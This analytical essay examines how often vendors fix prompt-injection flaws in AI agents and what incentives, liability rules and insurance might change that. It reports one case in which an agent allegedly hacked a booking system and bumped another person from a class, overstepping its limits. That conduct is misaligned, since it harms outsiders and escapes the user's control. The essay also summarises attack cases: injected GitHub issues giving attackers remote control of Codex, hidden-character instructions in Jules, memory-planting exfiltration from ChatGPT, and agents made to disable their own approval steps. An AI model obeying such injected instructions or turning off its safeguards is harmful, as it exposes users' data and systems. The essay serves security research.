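HackerOne's figures for all vulnerabilities don't reveal what share of prompt injections get fixed. AI flaws probably made up only about 2% of valid reports in the year to June 2025, so fixing all of them rather than none would raise the overall resolution rate by only about two percentage points. The overall figures still help explain how a backlog grows.

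### Faster fixes and a bigger backlog

According to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*, the number of open valid reports rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, and the backlog of critical reports rose 123%. Meanwhile, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. The latest year of platform data covers 92,194 valid reports.

HackerOne also surveyed 111 security leaders in six countries, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Seventy percent of the leaders said validated findings were entering their backlog faster than their teams could fix them. Some respondents worked for organisations that don't use HackerOne, so their answers don't directly describe the platform's backlog. HackerOne's summary gives the growth of the backlog but not its size. The company sells a service that helps organisations fix flaws.

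A company's backlog can more than double even when it resolves most of the reports it receives and fixes them faster than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts the year with 100 open reports, receives 1,000 new valid ones and resolves 869. It ends the year with 231 open, even if it fixed each of the 869 twice as fast as before. Its backlog has grown by 131%, the same as HackerOne's, although it resolved about 87 reports for every 100 it received.

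HackerOne's averages suggest that many reports stay open much longer than the average. About 79,000 valid reports arrived in the year to June 2024. If each had stayed open for 135 days, about 29,000 would have been open at a time (79,000 × 135 / 365). The same calculation with 92,194 reports and 62 days gives about 16,000, so the backlog should have shrunk by almost half. A surge of new reports shortly before the count could explain part of the difference. The rest must come from still-open reports, which the average leaves out.

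The figures look much worse in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, an earlier HackerOne analysis by Aggarwal and Singh that covers the twelve months to March 2026. The average time to fix a report fell by about 80%, but the number resolved each month also fell, by about 46%. The resolution rate for critical reports dropped from over 83% to under 40%. The backlog grew more than 21-fold during the year, which is hard to reconcile with a 131% rise over two years.

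The way HackerOne grouped the reports might explain some of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 valid reports arrive on the first day of every month. Companies fix 50 of each month's reports after 14 days and another 30 after 120 days, and never fix the other 20. By March 31, they will have fixed 80 of the previous April's reports, in 54 days on average, but only 50 of March's, in 14 days. The resolution rate will seem to have fallen from 80% to 50%, and the average time to fix by about three quarters, even though the companies didn't change how they handled reports.

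The size of the backlog can also mislead. If the count started from zero in April 2025 and 20 reports went unfixed every month, the backlog would grow from 20 at the end of April to 240 at the end of March 2026, a 12-fold rise. Aggarwal and Singh don't specify where their count started or whether they grouped reports by month of arrival. If they counted fixes in the month they happened, the 46% fall is real and worrying. The 131% figure is safer to use until HackerOne explains the difference.

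Fixes may not be getting faster elsewhere either. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, in which the average time to full resolution rose from 32 to 43 days.

### What an average leaves out

An average resolution time covers only resolved reports, so it can fall even when a team works no faster. For example, a team might receive 100 reports a year, 80 easy and 20 hard. If it fixes the easy ones in 20 days each and the hard ones in 200 in the first year, the average is 56 days. If it fixes the easy ones at the same speed in the second year and abandons the hard ones, the average falls 64%, to 20 days.

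This could easily happen with prompt injection if a vendor quickly fixes image leaks but leaves open the reports of assistants emailing data to the wrong person.

A survival curve includes the reports that are still open. It plots S(t), the probability that a report is still open t days after it arrived. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) defines S(t) as 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability that someone has resolved the report by then. For the imaginary team, the curve falls to 20% by day 20 in both years. It then reaches zero on day 200 in the first year, but stays at 20% in the second.

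Real records are harder to analyse because a report that has been open for 48 days might close on day 49 or never. Cyentia Institute shows how to handle this with 1,000 vulnerability records, 750 closed and 250 open. On day 0, companies closed 10 of the 1,000, so 99% remained open. On day 1, they closed 27 of the remaining 990, so the estimated share still open fell to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. Another 23 were open on day 1 but had no later observations, so they left the calculation, and day 2 began with 940. This procedure, called the Kaplan-Meier method, includes each open record until its last observation.

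The 750 closed records were open for an average of about 70 days and a median of 20. The curve showed about 36% of vulnerabilities still open after three months. Cyentia couldn't calculate a true average for the whole set because the longest record was still open.

Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* gives an average resolution time of 67 days for flaws found in Cobalt's tests, but customers took 3.2 years to fix half of all flaws, counting those still open. This second measure, the half-life, was 104 days for high-risk and critical flaws, about twice their average resolution time of 50 days.

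A survival curve for prompt injection would also have to account for flaws that vendors decline to fix. If a vendor accepts the risk and closes a report as "informative", the attack still works, so counting the closure as a fix would make the curve fall too fast. Dropping the report when it is closed would also be wrong, because the Kaplan-Meier method assumes that dropped reports are as likely to be fixed later as those still in the queue. The report should count as open unless the vendor later fixes the flaw.

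### What Cobalt's tests can show

Cobalt's data come from penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its own product. Cyentia analysed more than 16,500 of these tests, from nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that 38.4% of high-risk flaws in AI products were resolved, up from 21% the year before. This was still the lowest rate for any type of test, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

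That post also gives figures for prompt injection, but it doesn't say how often customers fixed it. Prompt injection apparently made up 37.6% of AI findings. Of the prompt injection findings, 34.4% were high-risk, compared with 32% of all AI findings. Prompt injection therefore accounted for about 40% of high-risk AI findings (0.376 × 0.344 / 0.32).

The available data are too limited to determine the fix rate for prompt injections. It could be anywhere from 0%, if customers fixed only other high-risk AI flaws, to 95%, if they fixed none of those other flaws. If they fixed prompt injections half as often as other high-risk AI flaws, they would have fixed about 24% of the prompt injections and 48% of the other flaws.

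The share of reported prompt injections that gets mitigated is probably below 38%. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its chief technology officer attributes the low resolution rate for AI flaws largely to problems within the models, which customers often can't fix. That applies to prompt injection more than to ordinary flaws in the software around a model. But customers can restrict what an injected agent may do, and a tester might accept such a restriction as a resolution.

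Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) also uses a broad definition of prompt injection. In one example, testers persuaded an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction with students. No third party attacked the user, so this was closer to a jailbreak.

The rise from 21% to 38% may not mean that customers got better at fixing prompt injections. Prompt injection made up 11.5% of findings in Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI products, and the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4%, so the 21% was mostly for other flaws. By 2026, customers had also had more time to fix any older findings still in the data.

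Cobalt reports that the time to resolve a serious AI flaw rose from 19 days to 36 over the same year, and infers that customers had moved on to harder fixes. That is plausible, and its 2025 report warned that the 19-day figure was "perhaps misleading" because customers fixed the easy flaws first. But late fixes to old findings would raise both the resolution rate and the average time, even if customers had always worked at the same pace. Cobalt also called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026, so the two figures may not be comparable.

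Cobalt sells these tests and benefits from evidence that companies need more of them. Cobalt claims in a 2026 post that two high-risk AI flaws remain unpatched for every one fixed, but a fix rate of 38.4% means about 1.6 unpatched flaws for every one fixed.

### Rehberger's August 2025 series

When a set of flaws is published, outsiders can look at each outcome. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published 29 posts about AI agents, mostly coding agents. In the introduction, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that many vendors had fixed flaws quickly, some within days, while others had ignored reports for months or stopped replying.

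Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the posts without counting the outcomes. Nine of them, covering five products, show how widely the outcomes varied:

| Product and flaw | Reported | Outcome at publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amp, three posts | Before August 2025 | Fixed |
| Kiro, project settings | July 15, 2025 | Fixed |
| ChatGPT, theft of chat history | October 2024 | No confirmed fix |
| ChatGPT Codex, remote control | June 10, 2025 | Declined the same day |
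| Google Jules, data theft | May 21, 2025 | Not fully fixed |
| Google Jules, remote control | June 1, 2025 | Closed as already known, with no date for a fix |
| Google Jules, hidden characters | May 26, 2025 | Not fixed |

Vendors had fixed the flaws in four of the nine posts (44%). Another four had no confirmed fix, and OpenAI had declined one. The nine posts aren't a random sample of the series, and six of them concern two products. Three other posts, on Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, describe flaws with CVEs, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were fixed. Counting all three as fixed would raise the share to seven of 12 (58%).

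The three posts on Jules appeared 74 to 84 days after Rehberger reported the flaws. Reports of all kinds that were resolved on HackerOne took 62 days on average, so some of the Jules fixes may have been late but still in progress. A count of fixes at publication depends partly on how long the researcher was willing to wait.

The hidden-character flaw was much older, however. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google accepted the underlying weakness in its Gemini models as a valid bug in February 2024. The weakness was still there almost 18 months later, when Rehberger used it to make Jules add and run hidden code. FireTail later reported what seems to be the same weakness, and Google declined to fix it. A count of Google's valid reports would include Rehberger's report but might leave out FireTail's.

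In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and found that vendors had left an "alarming number" of the flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. That explanation fits the attack in Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*. The injected agent downloaded malware over an unrestricted internet connection, and restricting that connection could make a coding agent less useful because it often needs to download software.

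It doesn't fit the hidden-character flaw in Jules, or another Jules flaw that leaked data by loading an image. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes the image-loading flaw as quite easy to fix.

OpenAI's refusal concerned a list of 71 approved internet domains for Codex, its coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* shows that anyone could rent a server under one of them, azure.com. An instruction in a GitHub issue could then get Codex to install software that let the attacker control its machine. OpenAI closed the report as "not applicable". A user who chose the approved list over full access had reason to expect it to keep attackers out, though OpenAI could argue that internet access was off by default and that its documentation warned of the risk.

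### IDEsaster and other sets

In December 2025 Ari Marzouk published a larger set of flaws under the name IDEsaster. They affected AI-assisted IDEs (programs for writing code) and related tools, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and GitHub Copilot. The attacks combined prompt injection with the tools' ordinary features to steal data or run code. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which had CVEs, according to The Hacker News (2025).

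At most 80% of the flaws therefore had a CVE, but a CVE doesn't show whether the vendor fixed the flaw. The totals don't separate fixed flaws from declined ones, so we can't calculate a mitigation rate from them. Marzouk works at Microsoft, according to the podcast Resilient Cyber. Many of the flaws were in competitors' products, though Microsoft's own Copilot was also affected.

Nobody seems to have retested either Rehberger's or Marzouk's full set, so the share fixed by now is unknown. It is probably higher than at publication, because vendors have had more time and faced more public pressure. A retest would be hard to interpret, since an attack might fail because the vendor blocked the route it used, a newer model ignores its wording, or the product no longer has the feature.

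Two sets of findings from the security company Tenable show how much the share of flaws fixed can vary between vendors. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws in Google's Gemini products, all of which Google had fixed. Tenable also found seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had addressed "some" of them by November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). If "some" means one to six, the two vendors together had addressed between four and nine of the ten. Tenable chose what to test and when to publish, so even an exact count wouldn't show that Google generally fixes more than OpenAI.

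### How the denominator changes the share

The nine Rehberger posts give a different share for each reasonable way of counting them:

| What goes into the count | Mitigated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products with every flaw fixed | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| All published posts | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Without the report OpenAI declined | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Also without the Jules report closed as already known | 4 of 7 | 57% |

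OpenAI could reasonably leave out a report it considered invalid, and Google could leave out one it treated as a duplicate. Leaving out both would raise the mitigated share by 13 percentage points without protecting any more users.

On a bounty platform, it matters even more whether the share is calculated from submitted or valid reports. Only about a quarter of HackerOne's submissions are valid, so if companies fixed 80% of valid reports, they would have fixed only 20% of submitted ones. For ordinary software, the 20% would be an unfair measure of companies' efforts, since many of the unfixed reports describe nothing that needs fixing.

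A vendor may reject a report of a prompt injection that works. Suppose researchers report 100 working injections to a vendor, which rejects 60 because they fall outside its rules and fixes 36 of the other 40. The vendor can truthfully say it mitigated 90% of valid reports, but it mitigated only 36% of the working attacks reported. The second figure is a better guide to the remaining risk for users.

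The share of reports with a fix could be higher or lower among disclosed reports than among valid ones, because a report's outcome affects whether it becomes public. The share also depends on whether it is calculated per organisation or across all findings combined. Cyentia found that the typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings, but that customers together had resolved only 52% of all findings. The gap is partly because the 52% includes minor flaws, and partly because organisations with many unresolved findings lower the combined rate more than they affect the typical organisation's rate.

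### What counts as mitigated

The share also depends on what counts as mitigated. Tenable told Google in April 2025 that a malicious page could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to an attacker. Google now prevents such data from leaving through the browsing tool, according to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*. This fix meets the definition of mitigation used for most software flaws, but it might not meet a stricter one that requires the model to stop following instructions from untrusted pages. Under the stricter definition, the share of mitigated prompt injections would probably be close to zero for any vendor.

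ChatGPT's image leak shows that one weakness can have several outcomes. Rehberger reported it in April 2023, according to his *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but only in the web version. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that an injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, Rehberger combined the two flaws so that a planted memory kept sending the user's later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI fixed this in September.

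A month later, Rehberger reported ways around the address check. One used a Microsoft storage domain that ChatGPT trusted. An attacker could open an account there and read the stolen data in the server's logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* says OpenAI had not confirmed a fix by August 2025, although Rehberger had noticed relevant changes. By then an attacker could steal past chats as well as new ones.

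Attacks that plant false memories in ChatGPT also came back. In December 2024, Tenable contacted OpenAI about a way for website comments to plant them through ChatGPT's search tool. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed no solution when it came out.

Of Rehberger's four reports, OpenAI eventually fixed two, declined one and left one without a confirmed fix, a fix rate of 50%. Counted as a single flaw, the image leak was partly fixed in December 2023, fixed in September 2024 and open again a month later.

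## Do model providers have enough incentive to fix the problem?

When a reported attack still works a year later, the vendor may have been unable to stop it or may have decided it wasn't worth stopping. Most of the weakness in the model itself seems to remain because model providers can't fix it. Weak incentives better explain why some agents lack limits on what they can do when fooled, since providers know how to build those limits and sometimes leave them out.

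### A simple model of the decision

Suppose attacks on one agent cause an expected loss of L a year, counting everyone they harm. The provider bears a share s of that loss, for example by compensating victims, and loses a further R because customers trust it less. A safeguard that stops the attacks costs C a year, including any sales the provider loses because the agent becomes less useful. A provider that cares only about profit will add the safeguard when sL + R is greater than C, whereas society gains from it when L is greater than C. If C is greater than sL + R but less than L, the provider will leave out a safeguard that would benefit society.

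In an example with invented numbers, attackers steal from 1,000 customers of an email assistant each year, and each theft costs the victim $50,000, so L is $50 million. The provider pays 10% of this ($5 million) and loses another $15 million through damage to its reputation. It could stop the thefts by requiring approval for every outgoing message, at a cost of $30 million. That would save it only $20 million, so it doesn't add the safeguard, even though doing so would prevent $50 million in customer losses. The provider would have to pay more than 30% of those losses for the safeguard to save it money ((30 − 15) / 50).

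The $30 million might consist of $10 million for engineering, $8 million because customers pay less for an assistant that interrupts them, and $12 million because some customers switch to a rival whose assistant doesn't. The rival gains that last $12 million, so it isn't a cost to society. If every provider had to add the same safeguard, nobody would switch, and the provider's cost would drop to $18 million, less than the $20 million it would save. It would then add the safeguard willingly, even though its share of the losses hadn't changed.

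The result also depends on how many thefts victims trace to the assistant. If they trace only half, the provider's compensation and lost sales both fall by about half, to $10 million in total. The safeguard's effectiveness matters too. If it stopped only a third of the thefts, it would prevent about $17 million in losses, which wouldn't justify even the $18 million cost, so leaving it out would be the right choice for everyone.

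### Who pays when an attack succeeds

Model providers may have too little incentive to fix prompt injection because they bear only a small share of the losses. According to Secure Agentics' *Who is actually accountable*, providers sell technology with known flaws they can't fix, then disclaim liability in their terms of service. The company that deploys the agent is left with the data protection duties, regulatory scrutiny, and damage to its operations and reputation.

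AI policy writer Dean Ball describes the same arrangement for software in general in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional. Developers offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability in long contracts that consumers have little power to negotiate. American courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the 20th century, but software disclaimers still mostly hold. A disclaimer that broad would cover losses from prompt injection even if it didn't mention them.

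Some clauses are narrower. Anthropic's terms for schools disclaim responsibility for third-party features that a customer chooses to use through Anthropic's services. If a school connected Claude to another company's email tool and an email containing an injected prompt arrived that way, Anthropic might rely on this clause. It's less clear that the clause would cover Claude's mistake in obeying the email.

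The best reply is that it may not matter who pays for the losses at first. If customers bear them and can tell which agents are safer, they will pay more for those agents, which gives providers a reason to make their agents safer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites a 2005 result by Hay and Spier that making users alone liable gives the best outcome if they can afford to pay for the harm they cause and can see how much a manufacturer invests in safety. Deployers also decide which accounts an agent can open, and they might connect all of them if they never had to pay for a theft.

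Contracts can also move losses back to the provider. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to investing more to avoid infringement. A provider that trusted its defences could offer the same protection against losses from prompt injection. Ball notes that cloud companies routinely cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses.

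### What buyers can see

Customers probably can't see enough for this reply to work fully. De Chiara and colleagues built a formal model of that situation. It concerns hallucinations, which are false outputs that an AI system produces without being attacked, but the incentives are similar. A developer privately decides how much to invest in an AI system's reliability, then sets a price. A user decides whether to buy the system, whether to pay for a check that catches only some of the errors in its output, and whether to take a risky action that could harm someone else.

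If only the user is liable, they have the right incentive to check the output and avoid bad risks. But the developer gains nothing by investing more, because buyers can't see the investment and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests more, but the user has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is better only when getting users to check is critical. Once the basic technology is reliable enough without those checks, developer liability can improve it further.

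They also found that progress can backfire. If people become better at checking, the developer may invest less, making the system less reliable. Better basic technology may also lead users to stop checking when they still should.

These results probably favour making providers liable for prompt injection, because attackers design injections so that the agent's actions look right, and agents often act while nobody is watching. But the model leaves out the deployer's choice of permissions. A deployer that would never spot an injected instruction can still deny the agent access to the payroll system, and it would have less reason to do so if the provider paid for every loss. In the model, only liability can motivate the developer, but a real provider also has a reputation to protect, so R isn't zero.

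Buyers also have some information about security. Providers publish attack success rates, and a bank can hire its own testers. A shop with five employees can't hire testers, though it benefits if the bank's demands improve the standard product. But the shop can't use the published rates to compare OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's. Ball would require developers to publish basic information on reliability, security and test performance, and wants independent evaluators to test models for particular uses. The shop would learn much more from a shared test of email assistants than from either company's average attack success rate.

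### Usefulness and competition

Even a provider that bore more of the losses might hesitate to limit its agent if customers would then choose a rival's. Davi Ottenheimer describes a version of this argument in flyingpenguin's *Unstoppable AI as the Business Model*. He writes that speakers at security events present an agent on an always-on server that holds login keys, can send mail and reads messages from an untrusted chat channel. They defend the design by saying that "limiting capabilities limits the value".

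This is often true of broad limits. A customer trying out an agent protected by CaMeL would notice the unfinished tasks on the first day but might never notice the lower risk of theft.

Ottenheimer replies by comparing restrictions on agents to brakes, which make it safe to drive faster and so don't make cars less valuable. A bank that would never give an unrestricted agent access to customer accounts might buy one that can't send data outside the bank. This argument seems right for banks, but a developer working alone on a hobby project may see only the interruptions.

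Narrow limits, such as loading images only from approved sites, have much smaller drawbacks. Competition is therefore a good explanation for why a provider is reluctant to require approval for every email, but not for why it would leave a known data leak through images unfixed for months.

### Is "unsolvable" an excuse?

Ottenheimer's main accusation is that the industry calls the whole problem unsolvable as an excuse for never limiting what agents can access. He accepts that nobody can reliably detect whether a piece of text is a malicious instruction. But permissions determine whether such an instruction can reach anything important, and he argues that programmers have had working ways to handle permissions for forty years.

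He also thinks the industry earns more from detection, because a company can sell a filter as a subscription, while a customer can set up an approval rule once and never pay for it again. This criticism is plausible for companies that sell filters, but it fits model providers less well because they mostly sell the agents themselves and often include permission controls. Anthropic's listed safeguards include approval workflows, configurable tool permissions, and models that pause before high-impact actions. Approval rules also take up customers' time, since someone has to answer every request.

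Ottenheimer's main evidence is that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon each have a command-line option that turns off approval requests. Anthropic's is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". He describes malware that looked for these agents on infected computers and started them with approvals off. He infers that approvals work, because the attackers had to disable them.

The malware case supports a weaker claim, because the malware was already running on the victim's computer, where it could choose how to start the agent and probably do much of the damage by itself. The case doesn't show whether approvals would stop an instruction hidden in a web page. Kiro is a better test, because an injection could get its agent to switch off the approval step. This fits Ottenheimer's own condition that a boundary holds only when nothing inside the agent can switch it off.

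The switches can also be useful, for example when a developer runs an agent overnight on a disposable machine that holds no secrets, where approval requests would only waste time. But using the same option on a laptop full of passwords is dangerous. A provider could allow it only inside an isolated environment, though this would annoy some customers.

Ottenheimer also praises models' refusals as a free safeguard that the industry undervalues. In a comparative study he cites, agent frameworks refused between about a third and half of adversarial instructions, so a company that relied on refusals would still need the permission limits he recommends.

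The charge of making excuses seems unfair to David C and OpenAI, since both also recommended ways to limit the damage. It fits better when a vendor uses the general difficulty of preventing prompt injection as a reason to leave a particular attack route open. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (Security Boulevard, 2026) says that when its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, vendors "almost universally" answered that it wasn't their problem. They treated prompt injections, user error and browser weaknesses as out of scope. The article doesn't give the number of vendors or reports, and the company had an interest in having its findings accepted, but Google and GitHub responded similarly to other researchers.

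### The case that incentives are adequate

Providers have reasons to care about prompt injection even if they never compensate a victim. Companies are unlikely to let an agent read their email if they expect the agent to leak it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. Anthropic also depends on a few customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue. If one big customer left after a theft, R could be very large, and big customers can afford to investigate what went wrong.

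Ortutay describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Ortutay's summary doesn't mention prompt injection, though a news story can cover only a small part of 93 pages. The summary does mention the risk that safety incidents could harm Anthropic's reputation and business. The disclosure is weak evidence of how much Anthropic will spend to prevent such incidents, because American law requires companies to disclose such risks before they sell shares.

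Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives each provider a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But if customers blame the whole industry for one company's leak, that company bears only part of the damage and has less incentive to prevent the leak.

Some providers may also care about losses they don't pay for. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of its directors. In the simple model, such a company might count some of L even when s is zero. Its directors decide how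 much, and the well-documented cases don't show Anthropic consistently fixing injections more thoroughly than its rivals.

OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to train GPT-Red, its attacking model. This is better evidence of effort than publishing test results or paying small bounties, which a company can do at little expense to look careful. A company that didn't care about prompt injection would be unlikely to have trained such a model. Some attacks still worked afterwards, which suggests that the remaining problem is hard.

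However, OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks didn't make the model less useful. Even a provider with weak incentives would want a safeguard that customers never notice. The dispute is mostly about safeguards that interrupt users or remove features. GPT-Red doesn't show how much usefulness OpenAI would give up for security.

### Telling unwillingness from inability

Comparing vendors with similar technology can help separate the two. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude already appeared to remove the hidden characters that Google declined to remove from Gemini's input. Google could presumably have done the same, so its refusal was a choice. That choice may have been reasonable if Google expected little harm, since a small L can justify doing nothing. But Google had earlier accepted the underlying weakness as a valid bug, which makes it harder to argue that the flaw was too minor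 to fix.

Of the coding agents that Aonan Guan attacked, GitHub's had much stronger limits than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could presumably have added similar ones. But Guan also got past GitHub's defences, so unwillingness to add limits can't fully explain why the attacks worked.

All six AI browser tools in LayerX's BioShocking test leaked data. That could mean that nobody knew how to prevent the attack, or that all six companies faced the same pressure to release a useful browser quickly. If the companies have similar incentives, comparing them can't show what any of them would do with stronger ones.

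Publicity is another test, because it can raise R without making a fix easier. If a vendor has known about a flaw for months and fixes it within days of a news story, it could probably have fixed the flaw earlier. Claude Cowork nearly fits this pattern, but Anthropic may have planned its changes before the publicity. Anthropic's quick fix for the file-reading flaw in Claude Code Action isn't a useful test either, because there is no sign that the company knew about the flaw before Microsoft reported it.

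Default settings are more revealing because they show whether a vendor turns on a safeguard it has already built. Kiro has a Supervised mode, but trusted projects start in Autopilot. Microsoft lets each customer decide whether to exclude outside email from Copilot's sources. Both vendors knew how to reduce the risk but chose not to impose the inconvenience on everyone. Customers may prefer it that way, but they need to understand the risk to choose well.

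A stronger test would run the same adaptive attacks on several vendors' finished agents, with the same tasks and permissions, then repeat them with every available safeguard turned on. A large drop in successful attacks would show that vendors had built substantial protection but left it off. The attacks that still worked would be better evidence that vendors are unable to stop them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

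### Negligence law

Lawsuits could raise the provider's share of the losses. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, which is roughly comparing C with L. In the earlier example, a provider that skipped an $18 million safeguard against $50 million in thefts would probably have been negligent.

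If courts were perfectly informed, both rules would lead the provider to add the safeguard. The rules differ in who pays for the harm that remains after the provider has taken reasonable care, and in what victims have to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and people still disagree about what reasonable care involves. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

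In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main legal basis for AI cases. He argues that negligence's flexibility suits models that people use for many purposes, and that it takes better account of a risky activity's benefits to others. He also proposes changes that would matter for prompt injection.

Tort law, which covers harms outside contracts, deals most readily with physical injury, and a stolen customer list injures nobody physically. One proposal, from Ramakrishnan, would extend the developer's duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries. It would allow a claim when a model causes economic loss by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. An agent that copies a company's files and sends them to a stranger seems to fit, because we would call it theft if a human employee did the same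 on purpose.

The other change is a malfunction rule. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, or does something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly says in Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's software. A malfunction rule would help victims of prompt injection, who can't inspect the model or its training.

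A provider would probably answer that the attacker caused the loss. It might also argue that customers couldn't legitimately expect complete protection, since it had warned them that no agent resists every injection. Such warnings are honest and useful, but they could also protect the provider in court. A judge could avoid rewarding the warning alone by asking what else the provider did, since a company that expects some attacks to succeed has more reason to limit the damage.

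Ramakrishnan also warns that liability could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a provider publishes its attack success rates, a victim's lawyer can use them to show that it knew about the danger. A provider that never ran the tests would leave less evidence. Less testing and disclosure would be especially harmful for prompt injection, because buyers already know too little. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check how developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

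### Harm to people outside the contract

Ball asks who should pay if an agent harms someone outside the transaction, and uses prompt injection as an example. The user may not have been able to foresee the attack. If the user isn't to blame and nobody can sue the developer, the injured person may get nothing. For instance, a supplier's confidential prices could leak because a customer's assistant opened a malicious email. The supplier never agreed to the assistant's terms of service and had no chance to choose a safer assistant.

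Agents can also harm outsiders without a prompt injection attack. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person who lost the place had no contract with the model provider and might not have known that an agent was involved.

Ball doubts that software developers can stay protected from lawsuits over AI, and suggests several compromises. Companies could accept a regulator in exchange for limits on their liability. Alternatively, an industry or public body could set security practices, and companies that followed them would be protected from lawsuits (a "safe harbor"). Companies could also choose to ignore the practices and risk losing in court.

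A safe harbor would work like the common rule in the earlier example, because careful providers would lose fewer customers to careless ones. Its value would depend on the practices it required. If providers only had to block a list of known injection phrases, they could meet the standard while their agents stayed easy to attack. Requiring agents to get approval before sending data to a new address would stay effective longer, since it doesn't depend on how attackers word their emails.

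Ball's more unusual idea is to have AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might get generous coverage, while a hospital would bear more of its own risk. Providers that took part would be shielded from other lawsuits. A reader commented that contracts can't settle what a negligent developer owes a stranger who never signed one. Ball's plan lets the contracts include compensation for outsiders, but the negotiating parties would have little reason to be generous, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum. Ball accepts that they could.

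### Dividing responsibility

Security Boulevard's article proposes dividing security duties between AI vendors and their customers, as cloud companies do with theirs. A cloud provider secures its buildings and hardware, while the customer secures its own data and accounts. For a finished chatbot, the AI vendor would secure the product, and the customer would manage access and decide what data to put in. For browsers and other tools that accept extensions, the vendor would enforce permissions and the customer would vet the extensions. A company that builds its own agent would be responsible for the design and data flows, while the model provider would remain responsible for the model and its safeguards.

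In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed framework that divides an AI system into five layers (CoSAI 2026). Application developers handle tasks such as controlling access and checking inputs, according to CoSAI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong*. Platforms that host models handle computer security and the tools for managing access. CoSAI treats the model provider as a separate layer, partly because earlier frameworks didn't settle who is responsible for a model's known susceptibility to prompt injection.

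In the email assistant example, the model provider would have to train and test the model against injections and report honestly how often they succeed. The deployer would decide whether the assistant can send mail without approval. If an injection led to a theft, the victim could ask which company had failed to do its part.

A framework like this doesn't force a provider to bear more of the losses if its terms still disclaim all liability. But customers could write the duties into contracts, and courts could use them as evidence of reasonable care. Vendors could also use the word "shared" to pass on risks that customers can't control. GitHub's rule on content that users choose to give an AI tool already passes on such a risk when the injection is in hidden text.

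### Insurance

Insurers could encourage safeguards before anything goes wrong, for example by charging a company less if its email assistant needs approval to send messages to new addresses. Companies would then have a reason to choose such assistants, and providers would have a reason to offer them. To set the price, an insurer would need to know how often attacks succeed and how much they cost, but few companies publish either figure.

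Insurers face a further problem when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $50,000 to a prompt injection. It expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, it will get between 4 and 16 claims in most years and can plan for them. But if all the companies use the same assistant and one email works against every copy, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the one bad year could bankrupt a small insurer.

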